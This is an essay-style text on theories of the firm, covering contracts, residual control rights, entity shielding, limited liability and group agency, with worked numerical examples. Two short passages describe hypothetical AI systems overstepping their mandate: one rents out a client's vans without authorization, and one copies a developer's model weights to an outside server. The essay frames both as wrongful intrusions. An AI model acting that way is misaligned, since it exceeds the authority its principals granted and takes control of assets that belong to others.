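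That works for a bank, which can raise its rate or ask Northline Inc. to guarantee a loan to Northline Vans Ltd., but not for a pedestrian injured by one of the vans. If a court awards her $900,000 and the subsidiary's assets and insurance total only $500,000, she ordinarily goes without the other $400,000. Unlike the bank, she had no chance to charge for the risk beforehand.

Entity shielding also binds outsiders. If a shareholder runs up gambling debts, his creditors generally can't seize the company's vans, even though they never agreed to leave them alone. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) recounts that the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman called this kind of protection indispensable to organizational law. They argued that owners could not feasibly create it by contract.

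Jensen and Meckling acknowledged, in a footnote, that statutes and court decisions limit what people can agree to and sometimes change their rights afterward. A defender of their view could add that strangers would have accepted these rules if asked in advance. Perhaps pedestrians would accept limited liability in return for cheaper deliveries, at least if delivery companies had to carry enough insurance. That might justify limited liability, but it wouldn't make it a contract, because nobody actually agreed to it.

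A defender of the web-of-contracts view does better to compare the firm to land. A property line binds trespassers who never agreed to it, yet nobody concludes from this that the field has interests. A company could likewise have a legal boundary that outsiders must respect, even if an AI could not wrong the company itself.

A company is therefore more than a set of contracts, because part of its boundary comes from law that binds everyone. The claim that only people have interests still holds, but an AI has to consider everyone its actions affect, including people like the pedestrian who have no dealings with the firm.

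An AI also has to know where a firm legally ends. Suppose a bank uses an AI to collect a personal debt from one of Northline's shareholders. Even if the bank never signed a contract promising not to take money from Northline Vans Ltd's account, doing so would be wrong. The money doesn't belong to the shareholder, and the subsidiary's lenders and suppliers gave it credit on the understanding that he couldn't use its money to pay his debts.

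## The firm as the assets its owner controls

A contract for the use of a van can cover its routes, fuel and insurance, but not every use that someone might think of in the next ten years. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that owning an asset means having the right to decide how it is used when no contract or law settles the question. Economists call such rights residual control rights. Grossman and Hart defined a firm as the set of assets it owns or controls.

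### Filling the gaps

Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells unexpectedly well, and the publisher wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention. The publisher can order the run if it owns the press, but if the printer owns the press, the publisher needs the printer's consent, which he can charge for.

An owner's power has limits. Hart imagines a tenant whose friend moves in and hates the color of the bedroom. The landlord decides whether to repaint, because he owns the house. But if the paint starts to peel, the tenant can probably insist that he repaint.

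Grossman and Hart thought that earlier theories had explained why contracts between separate firms go wrong, but not why a merger would help. A supplier who becomes an employee is as selfish as before. And if mergers always helped, one giant firm could buy every other business, keep each former owner as manager, pay her whatever the business earned, and interfere only when that made things better. Grossman and Hart argued that nobody can make a binding promise to interfere only then. The manager knows that the new owner can step in on anything the contract doesn't cover.

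In Grossman and Hart's model, ownership matters because it determines what each side has left if they cannot agree. That affects how they divide the gains, which both sides consider before deciding how much to invest. Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides always reach a sensible deal in the end, so all the waste comes from earlier investments that are too small or too large.

### The sorting machine

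Suppose Dana runs a parcel-sorting machine for Northline. Before they start working together, she can spend i on learning to run it well, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Their work together is then worth 20√i. If they separate and she owns the machine, she can earn 12√i by sorting for other people. She can't earn anything from her skill without the machine, and Northline needs her to get any value from it. No court could measure what she has learned, so Northline can't commit by contract to pay her for it. She and Northline split equally whatever they gain by working together instead of separately.

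The best i for the two of them together maximizes 20√i − i. An extra dollar spent on learning adds about 10/√i to the value, so Dana should stop when 10/√i = 1, which gives i = 100.

If Dana owns the machine, she receives her fallback plus half the gain from cooperating:

12√i + ½(20√i − 12√i) = 16√i

She stops when 8/√i = 1, at i = 64. If Northline owns the machine, she has no fallback and receives ½ × 20√i = 10√i, so she stops when 5/√i = 1, at i = 25.

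| | Dana invests | Joint value | Net gain | Dana's part | Northline's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both together | 100 | 200 | 100 | | |
| Dana owns the machine | 64 | 160 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| Northline owns the machine | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 |

Dana and Northline never fall out, but what she could earn if they did has half the weight in her decision, because her 16√i is midway between the 12√i she could earn alone and the 20√i they earn together. If Northline owns the machine at the start, it should sell the machine to Dana. She gains 39 from owning it and Northline loses 18, so any price between 18 and 39 leaves both better off.

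The answer changes if Northline's investment matters more. Suppose Northline can spend j on rebuilding its depots around the machine. This adds 40√j if it works with Dana, 24√j if it has the machine but not Dana, and nothing if it has no machine. By the same algebra, Northline invests 256 if it owns the machine, for a net gain of 384, and 100 if Dana owns it, for a net gain of 300. Dana's ownership would raise the net gain from her investment by 21 but lower the net gain from Northline's by 84, so Northline should own the machine. The total is then 459 instead of 396.

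Buying a supplier therefore strengthens the buyer's incentive to invest and weakens the supplier's. In Grossman and Hart's model, an owner of both firms may invest too much, because if talks fail she can run both for her own benefit. They concluded that one firm should buy the other when its investment matters much more than the other's, and that the two should stay separate when both investments matter.

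### The power to exclude

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) extended the model to many people and many assets. They reduced ownership to the power to keep others from using the asset.

In their example, a tycoon would pay 240 for gourmet meals on a luxury yacht, but the chef must first spend 100 learning a cuisine that he can't use anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef later needs agreement from both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal split among the three would give him 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef only needs agreement from the tycoon. They split the 240 equally, and the chef's share of 120 is enough for him to learn the cuisine.

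Hart and Moore also argue that the chef shouldn't own the galley while the skipper owns the hull. Neither part is any use alone, so splitting them gives two people a veto over everyone else's work. Assets that are useful only together should have one owner. Common ownership of unrelated assets only weakens somebody's incentive, which gives a firm a reason to stop growing even if its managers never become overworked.

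Being able to exclude people from the assets also gives an owner the power over workers that Hart pointed to in his answer to the grocer argument. An owner can dismiss one employee and keep everything else, so people have a reason to please whoever owns the things they work with.

On this account, Northline's drivers are as much a part of the business as its mechanics. The drivers are contractors, but they use Northline's vans, and Grossman and Hart don't distinguish between employees and contractors when the firm supplies all the equipment. Drivers with their own vans would be outside the firm. The vendor's dispatch software is also outside it, no matter how much the vans depend on it.

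If a firm is the assets its owner controls, Northline Inc. and Northline Vans Ltd are one firm, though legally separate, because one controls the other's vans. Hart recalls making this argument for the US government in two tax cases in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017). In one, the bank Wells Fargo said it had a business purpose for moving its real-estate leases into a separate subsidiary. Hart argued that the subsidiary was equivalent to a division, since Wells Fargo had total control of it. The government won. The other case, against the toolmaker Black and Decker, ended in a settlement.

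The theory explains large companies less well. The economist Bengt Holmström objected in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) that Hart and Moore's model explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Taken literally, the model implies that each asset should be owned separately, so that ownership can suit each worker's incentives. But a modern firm owns nearly everything its employees use. The model gives a much stronger reason for Dana to own a sorting machine than for a company with thousands of shareholders to own one.

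### Client lists and trucks

Grossman and Hart compared their theory with the American insurance industry, where the important asset is a list of clients. An agent who leaves can move his clients to another insurer if he owns the list, but not if the insurer he is leaving owns it.

An insurance agent who handles claims quickly gets most of his reward later, through commissions when clients renew. But the insurer can drive those clients away by raising its prices or cutting its service, and no contract can rule out every way of doing so. Owning the client list protects the agent, so Grossman and Hart expected agents to own it where renewals depend heavily on their work, as in car or fire insurance, and insurers to own it where customers tend to stay anyway, as in whole-life policies.

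The figures are consistent with this. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance but only about 12 percent in life insurance. Within life insurance, 46 percent of agents in one survey said they frequently placed term policies, which run for a few years and then need renewing, with companies that let the agent own the list, while 19 percent said the same of whole-life policies.

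The products in this comparison differ in many ways. The economist Howard Marvel had already suggested another explanation, that insurers who advertise heavily restrict their agents to stop them from steering customers to cheaper rivals. Grossman and Hart answered that his argument does not explain why life insurance is so different, though they accepted that a modified version could supplement theirs.

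A column on VoxEU, an economics site, describes a 2004 study by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard of what happened when trucking firms began to install computers in long-haul trucks. Before the computers, a driver who didn't own his truck could treat it badly without the firm knowing. If he owned it, he depended on a dispatcher who might leave it empty for days. The computers recorded how he drove, which solved the first problem but not the second. The theory predicts that firms should then own more of the trucks, and ownership did shift from drivers to firms.

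That is better evidence than the insurance figures because it follows a change in what contracts could cover, but it is not an experiment, since firms chose where to install the computers. Antràs calls the evidence on firms that work across borders suggestive in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*.

### A contract that needs no owner

The theory depends on contracts having gaps that matter. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that fully rational people could make the gaps harmless. For example, the owners of a coal mine and of a power plant built next to it may not foresee that in ten years they will quarrel about ash in the coal. But the theory assumes that they can foresee how much money they might gain or lose, since otherwise they couldn't decide what to invest. So they can write the contract in terms of gains and losses, and fill in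 the physical details when the time comes.

They still need a way to make each other tell the truth. Hart describes one, illustrated here with invented prices. The mine's manager says that suitable coal costs her $70 a ton to produce. The plant can accept this or challenge it by claiming the cost is $50. If it challenges, she pays a large fine to a third party and is then offered $60 a ton to supply the coal. If her cost really is $70, she refuses, and the plant pays a fine too. If it is $50, she accepts, which exposes the lie, and the plant receives her fine. She therefore has no reason to lie, and the plant has no reason to challenge an honest figure. With contracts like this, the parties could reward investment directly, and it would no longer matter who owned the mine.

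One weakness is that the two sides could agree to split a fine between themselves rather than give it to an outsider. Maskin (2002) replied in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that a gamble could replace the fine if both sides dislike risk. A side that made a false challenge would have to bet the other a huge sum on a coin toss. This punishes the challenger but gives the other side nothing on average.

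Hart accepted the logic, but eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published the scheme, he knew of no real contract that used it. If it solved the problem, he thought, lawyers and judges would have learned to use it by then. He concluded that people are not fully rational. Maskin had already suggested that limited rationality might explain why contracts are incomplete, and he never claimed that the work on ownership was worthless. Tirole (1999) argued that a theory of complete contracts might yet account for ownership. The critique therefore damages the proof more than the observation behind it, which is that companies sign contracts with gaps and owners fill them.

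In 2008 Hart and Moore proposed a different foundation, in which a contract acts as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. Someone who gets less than the contract allowed feels cheated and retaliates in small ways the contract doesn't forbid, such as doing shoddy work. Hart and Moore call this shading.

Suppose a part is worth $20 to a buyer. It usually costs the seller $10 to make, but there is a 20 percent chance that it will cost $16. A fixed price of $10 causes no resentment, but it prevents a sale when the cost is high. A contract that lets the buyer choose any price from $10 to $16 always allows a sale. But when the cost is $10 and the buyer pays $10, the seller feels cheated of the extra $6 he could have paid. If she responds by shading her performance, and this costs the buyer half that amount, or $3, the flexible contract is worth $6.40 to him on average, while the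 fixed one is worth $8. If high and low costs were equally likely, the flexible contract would be worth $5.50 and the fixed one $5.

Hart tested this in a laboratory with the economists Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder. Students played buyers and sellers, with two sellers competing for each buyer's contract. Many buyers chose a fixed price over a flexible contract and earned more that way. Sellers often shaded under flexible contracts but rarely under fixed ones, even though competition had left them with almost no profit. Shading cost a seller a little money, so if sellers had been purely selfish, they would never have shaded, and every buyer should have chosen the flexible contract.

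The experiment is good evidence that people resent a partner's choices more than a price set by competition. It is much weaker evidence about who should own a coal mine. Hart connects the two by arguing that when bargaining can fail or leave people resentful, what each side could do without the other matters again, and that depends on who owns what. He says the whole effort to explain the boundaries of firms has had "only partial success".

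### People and files

Some firms own few assets that an owner could keep other people from using. John Moore's *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991) starts from the premise that nobody can buy or sell a person's skills, so the way to influence people is to control the things they need. Grossman and Hart give the example of a law firm with one lawyer and one client, where buying the firm may not make the client any better able to get a special service from the lawyer. Hart and Moore ask what a boss would have authority over if he had no assets except people.

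In 1998, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales gave a broader answer, arguing that power can also come from access, meaning the ability to use or work with a critical resource such as a machine, an idea or another person. Access doesn't include the right to decide what happens to the resource, but someone with access can build skills around it and become hard to replace. Northline's chief dispatcher owns none of the business, yet after ten years with its route records she might be able to demand a large raise. Rajan and Zingales therefore included the people with access, along with the critical resources, in their definition of a firm.

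Files cause a different problem because anyone who can read one can copy it. This includes the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Grossman and Hart stress that when one party gains control of an asset, another loses it, which is true of a sorting machine but not of software. If Dana and Northline each had a full copy of a program that did the machine's job, both would have an owner's fallback. Dana would then invest 64 and Northline 256, for a total net gain of 480, compared with the 459 they could manage with a single machine.

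So under the model it seems best to give everybody a copy, but only on the assumption that Dana's copy doesn't make Northline's less valuable. If she could use hers to work for a rival, Northline might lose customers and would have less reason to pay for the program. Similarly, an agent could copy a client list in an evening, and the insurer's ownership of the list is worth something only if law or contract stops him from using the copy.

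A firm can have the legal right to decide who uses a file but lack the practical power to exclude others. A developer that keeps its model's weights on its own servers and sells only the model's answers can decide who uses the model. If the weights leak, the developer keeps whatever rights the law gives it but may be unable to stop a stranger from running them. Customer data is a harder case because the law may let customers decide some of its uses. If a firm ends where its power to exclude ends, the boundary of a company like this depends more on passwords and physical security than on legal ownership.

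### Decisions that belong to someone else

An AI would intrude on a firm if it made a decision about an asset that was the owner's to make. Suppose Northline asks an AI to plan its vans' daytime routes. The AI notices that the vans stand idle at night, rents them to a bakery, returns them by six with full tanks and pays the money to Northline. This is an intrusion even though no contract forbids it and everyone may be better off, because Northline handed over only the daytime routes and kept every other decision about the vans. The AI should have asked someone with the authority to agree.

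An AI that copied a developer's weights to an outside server would also intrude, even though the original file stayed where it was, because the developer is entitled to decide who can have the weights.

Like the contract view, this standard is hard to escape by reorganizing, since the same managers would decide about the vans whichever subsidiary held them. It also allows persuasion and hard bargaining. The publisher who offers $3,501 for a day's printing leaves the decision about the press to its owner, who can still refuse.

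But the standard gives Northline little protection against an attack on its dispatch vendor. Under it, an AI that shut down the vendor's servers would wrong the vendor but not Northline, because the AI would not have made a decision about any asset Northline owns.

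## The firm as a legally separate pool of assets

Northline Inc. and Northline Vans Ltd are one firm in Grossman and Hart's account, but they are legally separate companies, so a fuel supplier with an unpaid bill can ordinarily collect only from the one that bought the fuel.

In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argued that this kind of division makes something a legal entity. Anyone at the center of many contracts needs managers with authority to sign them and a pool of assets that the other parties can seize if the managers break their promises. A woman who runs a business in her own name has both, but her pool is everything she owns. A legal entity has a pool of its own, and the business's creditors have a better claim on it than the owners' personal creditors do. Hansmann and Kraakman considered this priority the one essential contribution of company,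 partnership and trust law, and thought limited liability much less important.

Under Hansmann and Kraakman's definition, even a marriage in Wisconsin counted as an entity, because only creditors of the marriage could claim the marital property. In California, one spouse's separate creditors could claim all of the marital property, so the couple had less protection than they would have had as unmarried co-owners. Hansmann and Kraakman suggested that marriage there might be an "anti-entity".

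### Two shields

In 2000, Hansmann and Kraakman called the protection of the firm's assets "affirmative" asset partitioning and the protection of the owners' assets "defensive" asset partitioning. In *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) renamed these entity shielding and owner shielding. Limited liability is complete owner shielding. A weaker form of owner shielding survives in English partnerships, where a partner's personal creditors have first claim on his house and the partnership's creditors can take what is left.

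Entity shielding comes in three strengths:

| Strength | What an owner's personal creditors can reach | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The owner's share of the firm's assets, after the firm's own creditors have their money | Traditional partnership |
| Strong | The owner's shares, but not the assets behind them | Business corporation |
| Complete | Nothing | Charity |

Strong shielding adds protection against forced liquidation, which matters when a business is worth more running than in pieces. Suppose a partnership is worth $1 million as a going concern but only $700,000 if liquidated, and it owes its suppliers $700,000. One partner also owes a casino $50,000 that he can't pay. The casino would get nothing from a breakup, because the suppliers would take all the money. But if it can force one, the partners stand to lose $300,000 between them, so they would do better to pay the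 gambler's debt. This is another form of hold-up, and the casino couldn't use it against a corporation. It could take the gambler's shares, but it generally couldn't break up the company unless it held a majority.

### Who gets paid

Suppose Elena owns a bakery company with assets of $100,000 and debts of $80,000. She has $50,000 in other assets and $120,000 in personal debts. Omar has the opposite problem. His boatyard company has assets of $40,000 and debts of $80,000, but he has $110,000 in other assets and $60,000 in personal debts.

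If the law put everything Elena owns into one pool and everything Omar owns into another, each pool would hold 150. Elena's creditors would have claims of 200, so each would get 75 percent of their claim. Omar's creditors would have claims of 140, so he could pay them all in full and keep 10.

If the law keeps the pools separate, the bakery's creditors take their 80 first. The remaining 20 belongs to Elena as the shareholder, so her personal creditors have 70 to cover debts of 120 and recover about 58 percent. The boatyard's creditors get 40, or half of what the company owes them. Omar pays his personal creditors in full and keeps 50.

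| | Claim | One pool | Separate pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery's creditors | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Elena's personal creditors | 120 | 90 | 70 |
| Elena | | 0 | 0 |
| Boatyard's creditors | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Omar's personal creditors | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Omar | | 10 | 50 |

Entity shielding accounts for the whole change at the bakery, where limited liability makes no difference because the company can pay its debts. Limited liability accounts for the whole change at the boatyard. Without it, the boatyard's creditors would take the company's 40 and collect the other 40 from Omar.

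Neither shield adds to the money available when the bills come due, so any gain has to come earlier, through cheaper credit. A flour merchant can judge the bakery by its ovens and sales without finding out what Elena owes elsewhere. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a company that owns both hotels and oil fields. If it puts them in separate subsidiaries, the same board still runs everything, but a firm that supplies the hotels with linen on credit no longer has to worry much about the oil business.

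Separate pools also have drawbacks. Small pools fail more easily than large ones. The boatyard is insolvent on its own, though Omar could pay everyone if there were a single pool. Owners can also move assets after borrowing against them. Elena might get a personal loan because she owns a truck, then transfer the truck to the company, where the bakery's creditors have first claim on it.

Hansmann and Kraakman argued that such a transfer should normally help even Elena's personal creditors, because she would have little reason to make it unless her shares gained more value than the truck had in her hands. That is plausible while she is solvent. Once she is close to bankruptcy, she may move the truck because somebody else will bear the loss.

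### Why contracts are not enough

Without company law, the flour merchant and Elena's dentist would have equal claims on everything she owns. She could promise the merchant first claim on the ovens, but her promise wouldn't bind the dentist. She would need a waiver from every current and future personal creditor.

Collecting the waivers would be expensive, and Elena would be tempted to skip some, because a new lender will charge her less if he doesn't have to sign one. The temptation is greatest when she is short of money, which is when the bakery's creditors most need the protection. They could sue her for breaking her promise, but she might have nothing left to pay them with, and the lender never promised them anything. The problem is worse with several owners, because each one who skips a waiver gets the whole saving on his own loan, while all of them share the damage to the firm's credit.

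Company law replaces all these waivers with one rule that the owner can't bargain away. When Hansmann and Kraakman wrote, ordinary secured lending, in which a borrower pledges particular property to a lender, was not a good substitute because American law required a filing that named each secured creditor. A business would have needed a new filing almost every time it dealt with a new supplier. They accepted that a more flexible law of secured lending might one day serve part of the same purpose.

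Limited liability is much easier to create by contract, because it requires waivers only from the firm's own creditors. Before 1855, English companies that lacked it wrote it into their contracts and put "Limited" after their names. An English court upheld such a clause in 1852.

### From Roman slaves to Delaware trusts

If Hansmann and Kraakman are right, large firms should be able to do without limited liability but not without entity shielding. Hansmann and colleagues examined this in ancient Rome, medieval Italy, England and the United States.

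Ordinary Roman partnerships had no entity shielding, and most had only a few members. Wealthy Romans more often gave a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with. If the business failed, the master could generally lose no more than the fund and whatever he had taken out of it. But his personal creditors could apparently claim the fund on equal terms with the business's creditors. Hansmann and colleagues know of no other important type of business with limited liability and no entity shielding. They think this combination made sense because each fund had a single owner, who could have used entity shielding to hide his wealth from his personal creditors in his slaves' businesses.

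In medieval Italy, a partnership's creditors gradually gained first claim on its assets. The claim was local, so people who had lent to the branch in Bruges had first claim on the assets there. A city's courts had little power beyond the city, and merchants who couldn't pay often fled. Sea voyages allowed stronger shielding of a venture's assets. In a *commenda*, an investor supplied capital to a trader for one round trip, and the investor's personal creditors generally could not break up the venture before it ended. The goods were in a ship's hull or a foreign port, away from the investor's other property, so the legal boundary nearly matched a physical one. This makes the *commenda* closer than most firms to the membranes that Critch describes.

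In *Craven v. Knight* (1683), the English Court of Chancery ruled that a bankrupt partnership's assets must go to the partnership's creditors first. England already had nearly a thousand joint-stock companies, some with thousands of shareholders, by 1844, when Parliament let businesses incorporate as of right. Parliament withheld limited liability until 1855. California made shareholders liable for their proportionate share of a company's unpaid debts from 1849 to 1931.

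This is good evidence that large firms can do without limited liability. The evidence that they need entity shielding is weaker. Hansmann and colleagues found little direct proof that the early English and Dutch trading companies had the strong form. They inferred it largely from the shares being tradable, since investors would worry about who bought shares if a new shareholder's creditors could break up the company. But this assumes a link between tradable shares and strong shielding, which is one of the things we should be using the history to test. *Craven v. Knight* is direct evidence of a rule, but it doesn't show that English partnerships needed the rule to grow.

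Large noncommercial corporations were common centuries before business ones. In *Legal Entities, Asset Partitioning, and the Evolution of Organizations* (2002), Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire suggested that this is partly because of the cost of policing the line between a firm's assets and its owners'. The line is easier to police in a charity, where nobody has a right to take out the profits.

That cost has since fallen because accounting has improved and courts have more experience, and even a tiny American business can now have both shields. A 1988 Delaware statute created a business trust that has strong entity shielding and limited liability and lets its owners decide nearly everything else. But easy access to these shields also encourages abuse. Hansmann and colleagues point to the bankruptcies of Enron and WorldCom, whose many separate entities made it hard for investors to judge the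 companies' finances. They also describe trusts that wealthy people set up to keep property from their personal creditors.

### Promises between owners

Morgan Ricks, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* that this theory pays too little attention to what owners need from each other. In his view, the law of companies and partnerships lets co-owners give up their property rights in specific business assets, and this may be just as essential as shielding those assets from creditors.

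Suppose four friends own 40 vans in common. Under ordinary property law, any of them can ask a court to divide or sell the vans, and a promise not to ask is binding only for a limited time. If a company owns the vans, the friends own shares, and none of them has a claim to any particular van. Each can put money into the business without fearing that another will force the vans to be divided or sold. Hart and Moore gave a similar reason why the chef shouldn't own the yacht's galley while the skipper owns its hull.

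Ricks's problem would arise even if none of the four friends ever borrowed money. But it can't explain why Elena incorporated her bakery or why Northline Inc. has a wholly owned subsidiary, because the bakery and the subsidiary each have only one owner. The two theories are compatible. Hansmann and Kraakman had already described protection against owners who want to withdraw as a possible third element of asset partitioning. Ricks better explains why several people would combine their property in a company, while Hansmann and Kraakman better explain why one owner would divide hers.

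### Limited liability and the people who never lent

Limited liability can make reckless bets attractive to a company's owner. Suppose a company owes 80 and has only 40 left. Its owner can stake the 40 on a venture with a one-in-four chance of returning 120 and a three-in-four chance of returning nothing. The venture returns 30 on average, a loss of 10. But the owner gets nothing if she declines the bet, and has a one-in-four chance of keeping 40 if she takes it. The bet cuts the creditors' average recovery from 40 to 20. If she were personally liable for the debts, and rich enough to pay them, she would turn it down.

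Against this, Hansmann and Kraakman list several advantages of limited liability. As Jensen and Meckling had noted, shareholders don't have to track each other's wealth. They all gain or lose in proportion to their shares, however rich they are, which makes it easier to agree on what the company should do. Shares are also easier to trade. Creditors monitor the managers more closely because they can't collect from the shareholders, and nobody has to pursue thousands of small investors for money.

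The boatyard's bank can allow for the risk when it sets its terms, but the pedestrian injured by a Northline van could not. Hansmann and Kraakman argued that if a company's legal form determines how much its victims can collect, owners will choose the form partly to avoid paying them. They called limited liability for torts (wrongful injuries) a historical accident. The rule took hold when injury claims were rarely large enough to bankrupt a company.

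Hansmann and Kraakman proposed a different rule in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). Each shareholder would owe a proportionate share of whatever the company could not pay its victims, with no upper limit. Someone with 5 percent of the shares would owe 5 percent of the shortfall. Northline Inc. owns all of Northline Vans Ltd, so it would owe the pedestrian the whole $400,000 that the subsidiary couldn't pay. Because nobody would have to cover another shareholder's part, the shares should still be easy to trade. Limited liability would still apply to lenders' claims, and lenders would be paid before the victims in the company's bankruptcy, so they wouldn't need to investigate the shareholders' wealth.

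The main replies were that unlimited shareholder liability would be hard to enforce, across American states according to Janet Cooper Alexander and across national borders according to Joseph Grundfest. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, answered that both critics relied largely on procedural obstacles. Congress could remove some of these obstacles within the United States, but it could not make foreign courts collect from shareholders, and shares in dangerous businesses might end up with investors in countries whose courts refused to do so.

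Other critics would keep the victims' claim but choose a different defendant. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that proportionate liability could require thousands of lawsuits where one should be enough. He would impose liability on whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, whether or not they owned shares. He also cites an estimate that limited liability costs the American economy 20 percent of its output, which is very hard to believe. Glynn, in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, would consider making top executives liable for the company's torts.

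Some defenders of limited liability doubt that there is much of a problem, because companies and their insurers usually pay. They probably do for most accidents, but not for the largest disasters. Asbestos claims, for example, drove the insulation maker Owens Corning into bankruptcy in 2000.

The case for change is strongest against parent companies and other controlling owners. They are easy to find, they can make the business safer, and a victim needs to sue only one of them. The case is much weaker against someone with a few shares in a pension plan, who can do little about how the company drives its vans, and suing that person might cost more than they owe.

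Entity shielding affects injured strangers too. Suppose Elena, driving her own car outside work, injures a cyclist who may never have heard of the bakery. Her personal debts total 120, including the 12 she owes him. He would get 9 if the law put all her assets in one pool, but he gets only 7 because the bakery's creditors have first claim on the bakery's assets.

### Moving the line

Law creates this boundary, and owners can move it with a signature. If Northline transfers the 40 vans to a new subsidiary, the business carries on as before, but the fuel supplier gave credit to a company with 40 vans and now has a claim against a company with none. So does anyone whom one of the vans injured the week before. (Courts can reverse some transfers of this kind, and occasionally they hold the parent liable.)

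Critch's test of consent misses this harm. Northline's own managers chose to move the vans, so nobody violated the company's boundary. The people harmed are outside that boundary, and nobody asked for their consent. An AI that carried out the transfer would need to consider them as well as Northline, even if every manager and shareholder had approved.

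## The organization as an agent in its own right

A pool of assets cannot decide anything, so when Northline moves its vans to a new subsidiary, somebody has to make that choice. People commonly say that Northline chose. Jensen and Meckling thought this was a misleading way to talk about many people with conflicting aims. Other writers take it literally and hold that some organizations have views and goals of their own.

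### Three theories of the corporate person

Lawyers have long had three rival theories of what a corporation is. The concession theory holds that the state creates a corporation, which has only the powers the state grants. The aggregate theory holds that a corporation is its members under a collective name, so its rights are theirs. The real-entity theory, which the German historian Otto von Gierke championed in the nineteenth century, holds that an organized group exists in its own right and that the law recognizes it but does not create it.

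In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court struck down New Hampshire laws that enlarged the college's board and gave the state power over it. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the college's charter was a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. He ruled for the college even though he also described a corporation as an artificial being with only the properties its charter gives it. This is the concession theory, which seems to favor the state.

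The Supreme Court decided *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) on a narrow point about who could assess the railroad's fences for tax, though people often cite it as the case that made corporations persons under the Constitution. Kuipers (2012) points out in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that the statement about personhood appears only in the headnote, a court reporter's summary with no legal force. According to the headnote, the chief justice announced before the argument that all the justices thought the guarantee of equal protection covered corporations. He gave no reasons, but Justice Stephen Field had given some in a related lower-court case, where he used the aggregate theory and said that courts should look past the corporate name to the people behind it.

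*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) struck down limits on what corporations and unions could spend on political speech independently of candidates. The majority treated corporations as associations of citizens, which is close to the aggregate theory. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, called corporate personhood a useful legal fiction. He defended the limits on corporations with a view much like the one Marshall had used to protect a college from a state legislature.

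In 1926 the American philosopher John Dewey argued that people had used each theory of what a corporation is to support opposite conclusions, so no such theory could determine its rights. The real-entity theory is as flexible as the others. If a trade union exists independently of the state, the state may have less right to control it, but the union can also do wrong and owe damages. Dewey thought courts should ask what would follow from giving an organization particular rights and duties.

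Dewey's argument is convincing about legal rights, but it doesn't settle whether an organization can hold a view of its own, because that depends on how the organization works.

### Three judges and a retrial

The main modern argument that organizations can hold such views starts from a problem with voting. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, borrows an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

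| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. If the judges vote on the result, the appellant gets a retrial even though a majority rejects each possible ground for it. If they vote on the grounds and let the law determine the result, she gets no retrial, although two of the three judges think she should have one.

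Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its majority on every question or make sure that its views fit together, but it can't count on doing both. In 2002 he and the philosopher Christian List proved that a cleverer voting rule won't help. When questions are logically connected in this way, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any consistent set of views the members might hold.
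- It gives every member's views equal weight.
- It settles each question only by the members' views on that question, and treats all questions alike.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group views.

An organization that lasts for years can't treat a result like the retrial vote as a curiosity, as a court might, because its earlier decisions limit its later ones. Pettit's example is a political party that votes on taxes in March, defense spending in June and other spending in September. A company's board can face the same problem. Suppose Northline has enough cash for new vans or a new depot but would have to borrow to buy both. Its three directors vote on borrowing in March, the vans in June and the depot in September.

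| | Borrow? | Buy vans? | Open depot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Director 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Director 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

If the directors follow the majority each time, Northline will order the vans and then sign a lease it can't pay for. They could reverse an earlier decision, and sometimes they should. But lenders and suppliers will stop trusting a company that does this whenever its past decisions become inconvenient. So Northline will often have to accept what those decisions imply, which here means going without a depot even though two of the three directors want one.

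Pettit also describes a group that adopts a view all its members reject. The workers who own a company are considering giving up a pay raise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each condition, so if the group votes on the conditions separately and bases its decision on the results, it approves the sacrifice.

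Pettit concludes that the group is an agent distinct from its members. It forms its views by a process that keeps them consistent over time, and those views can differ from what every member thinks. He doesn't think this requires a separate group mind, because anyone who copied all the members' judgments, and their willingness to follow the procedure, would also have copied the group's judgments. He calls such groups persons because others can hold them to what they have said. A party that promises lower taxes and higher spending on everything deserves criticism for the inconsistency, while a population that gives the same answers in an opinion poll may consist entirely of people with consistent views.

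### What an agent needs

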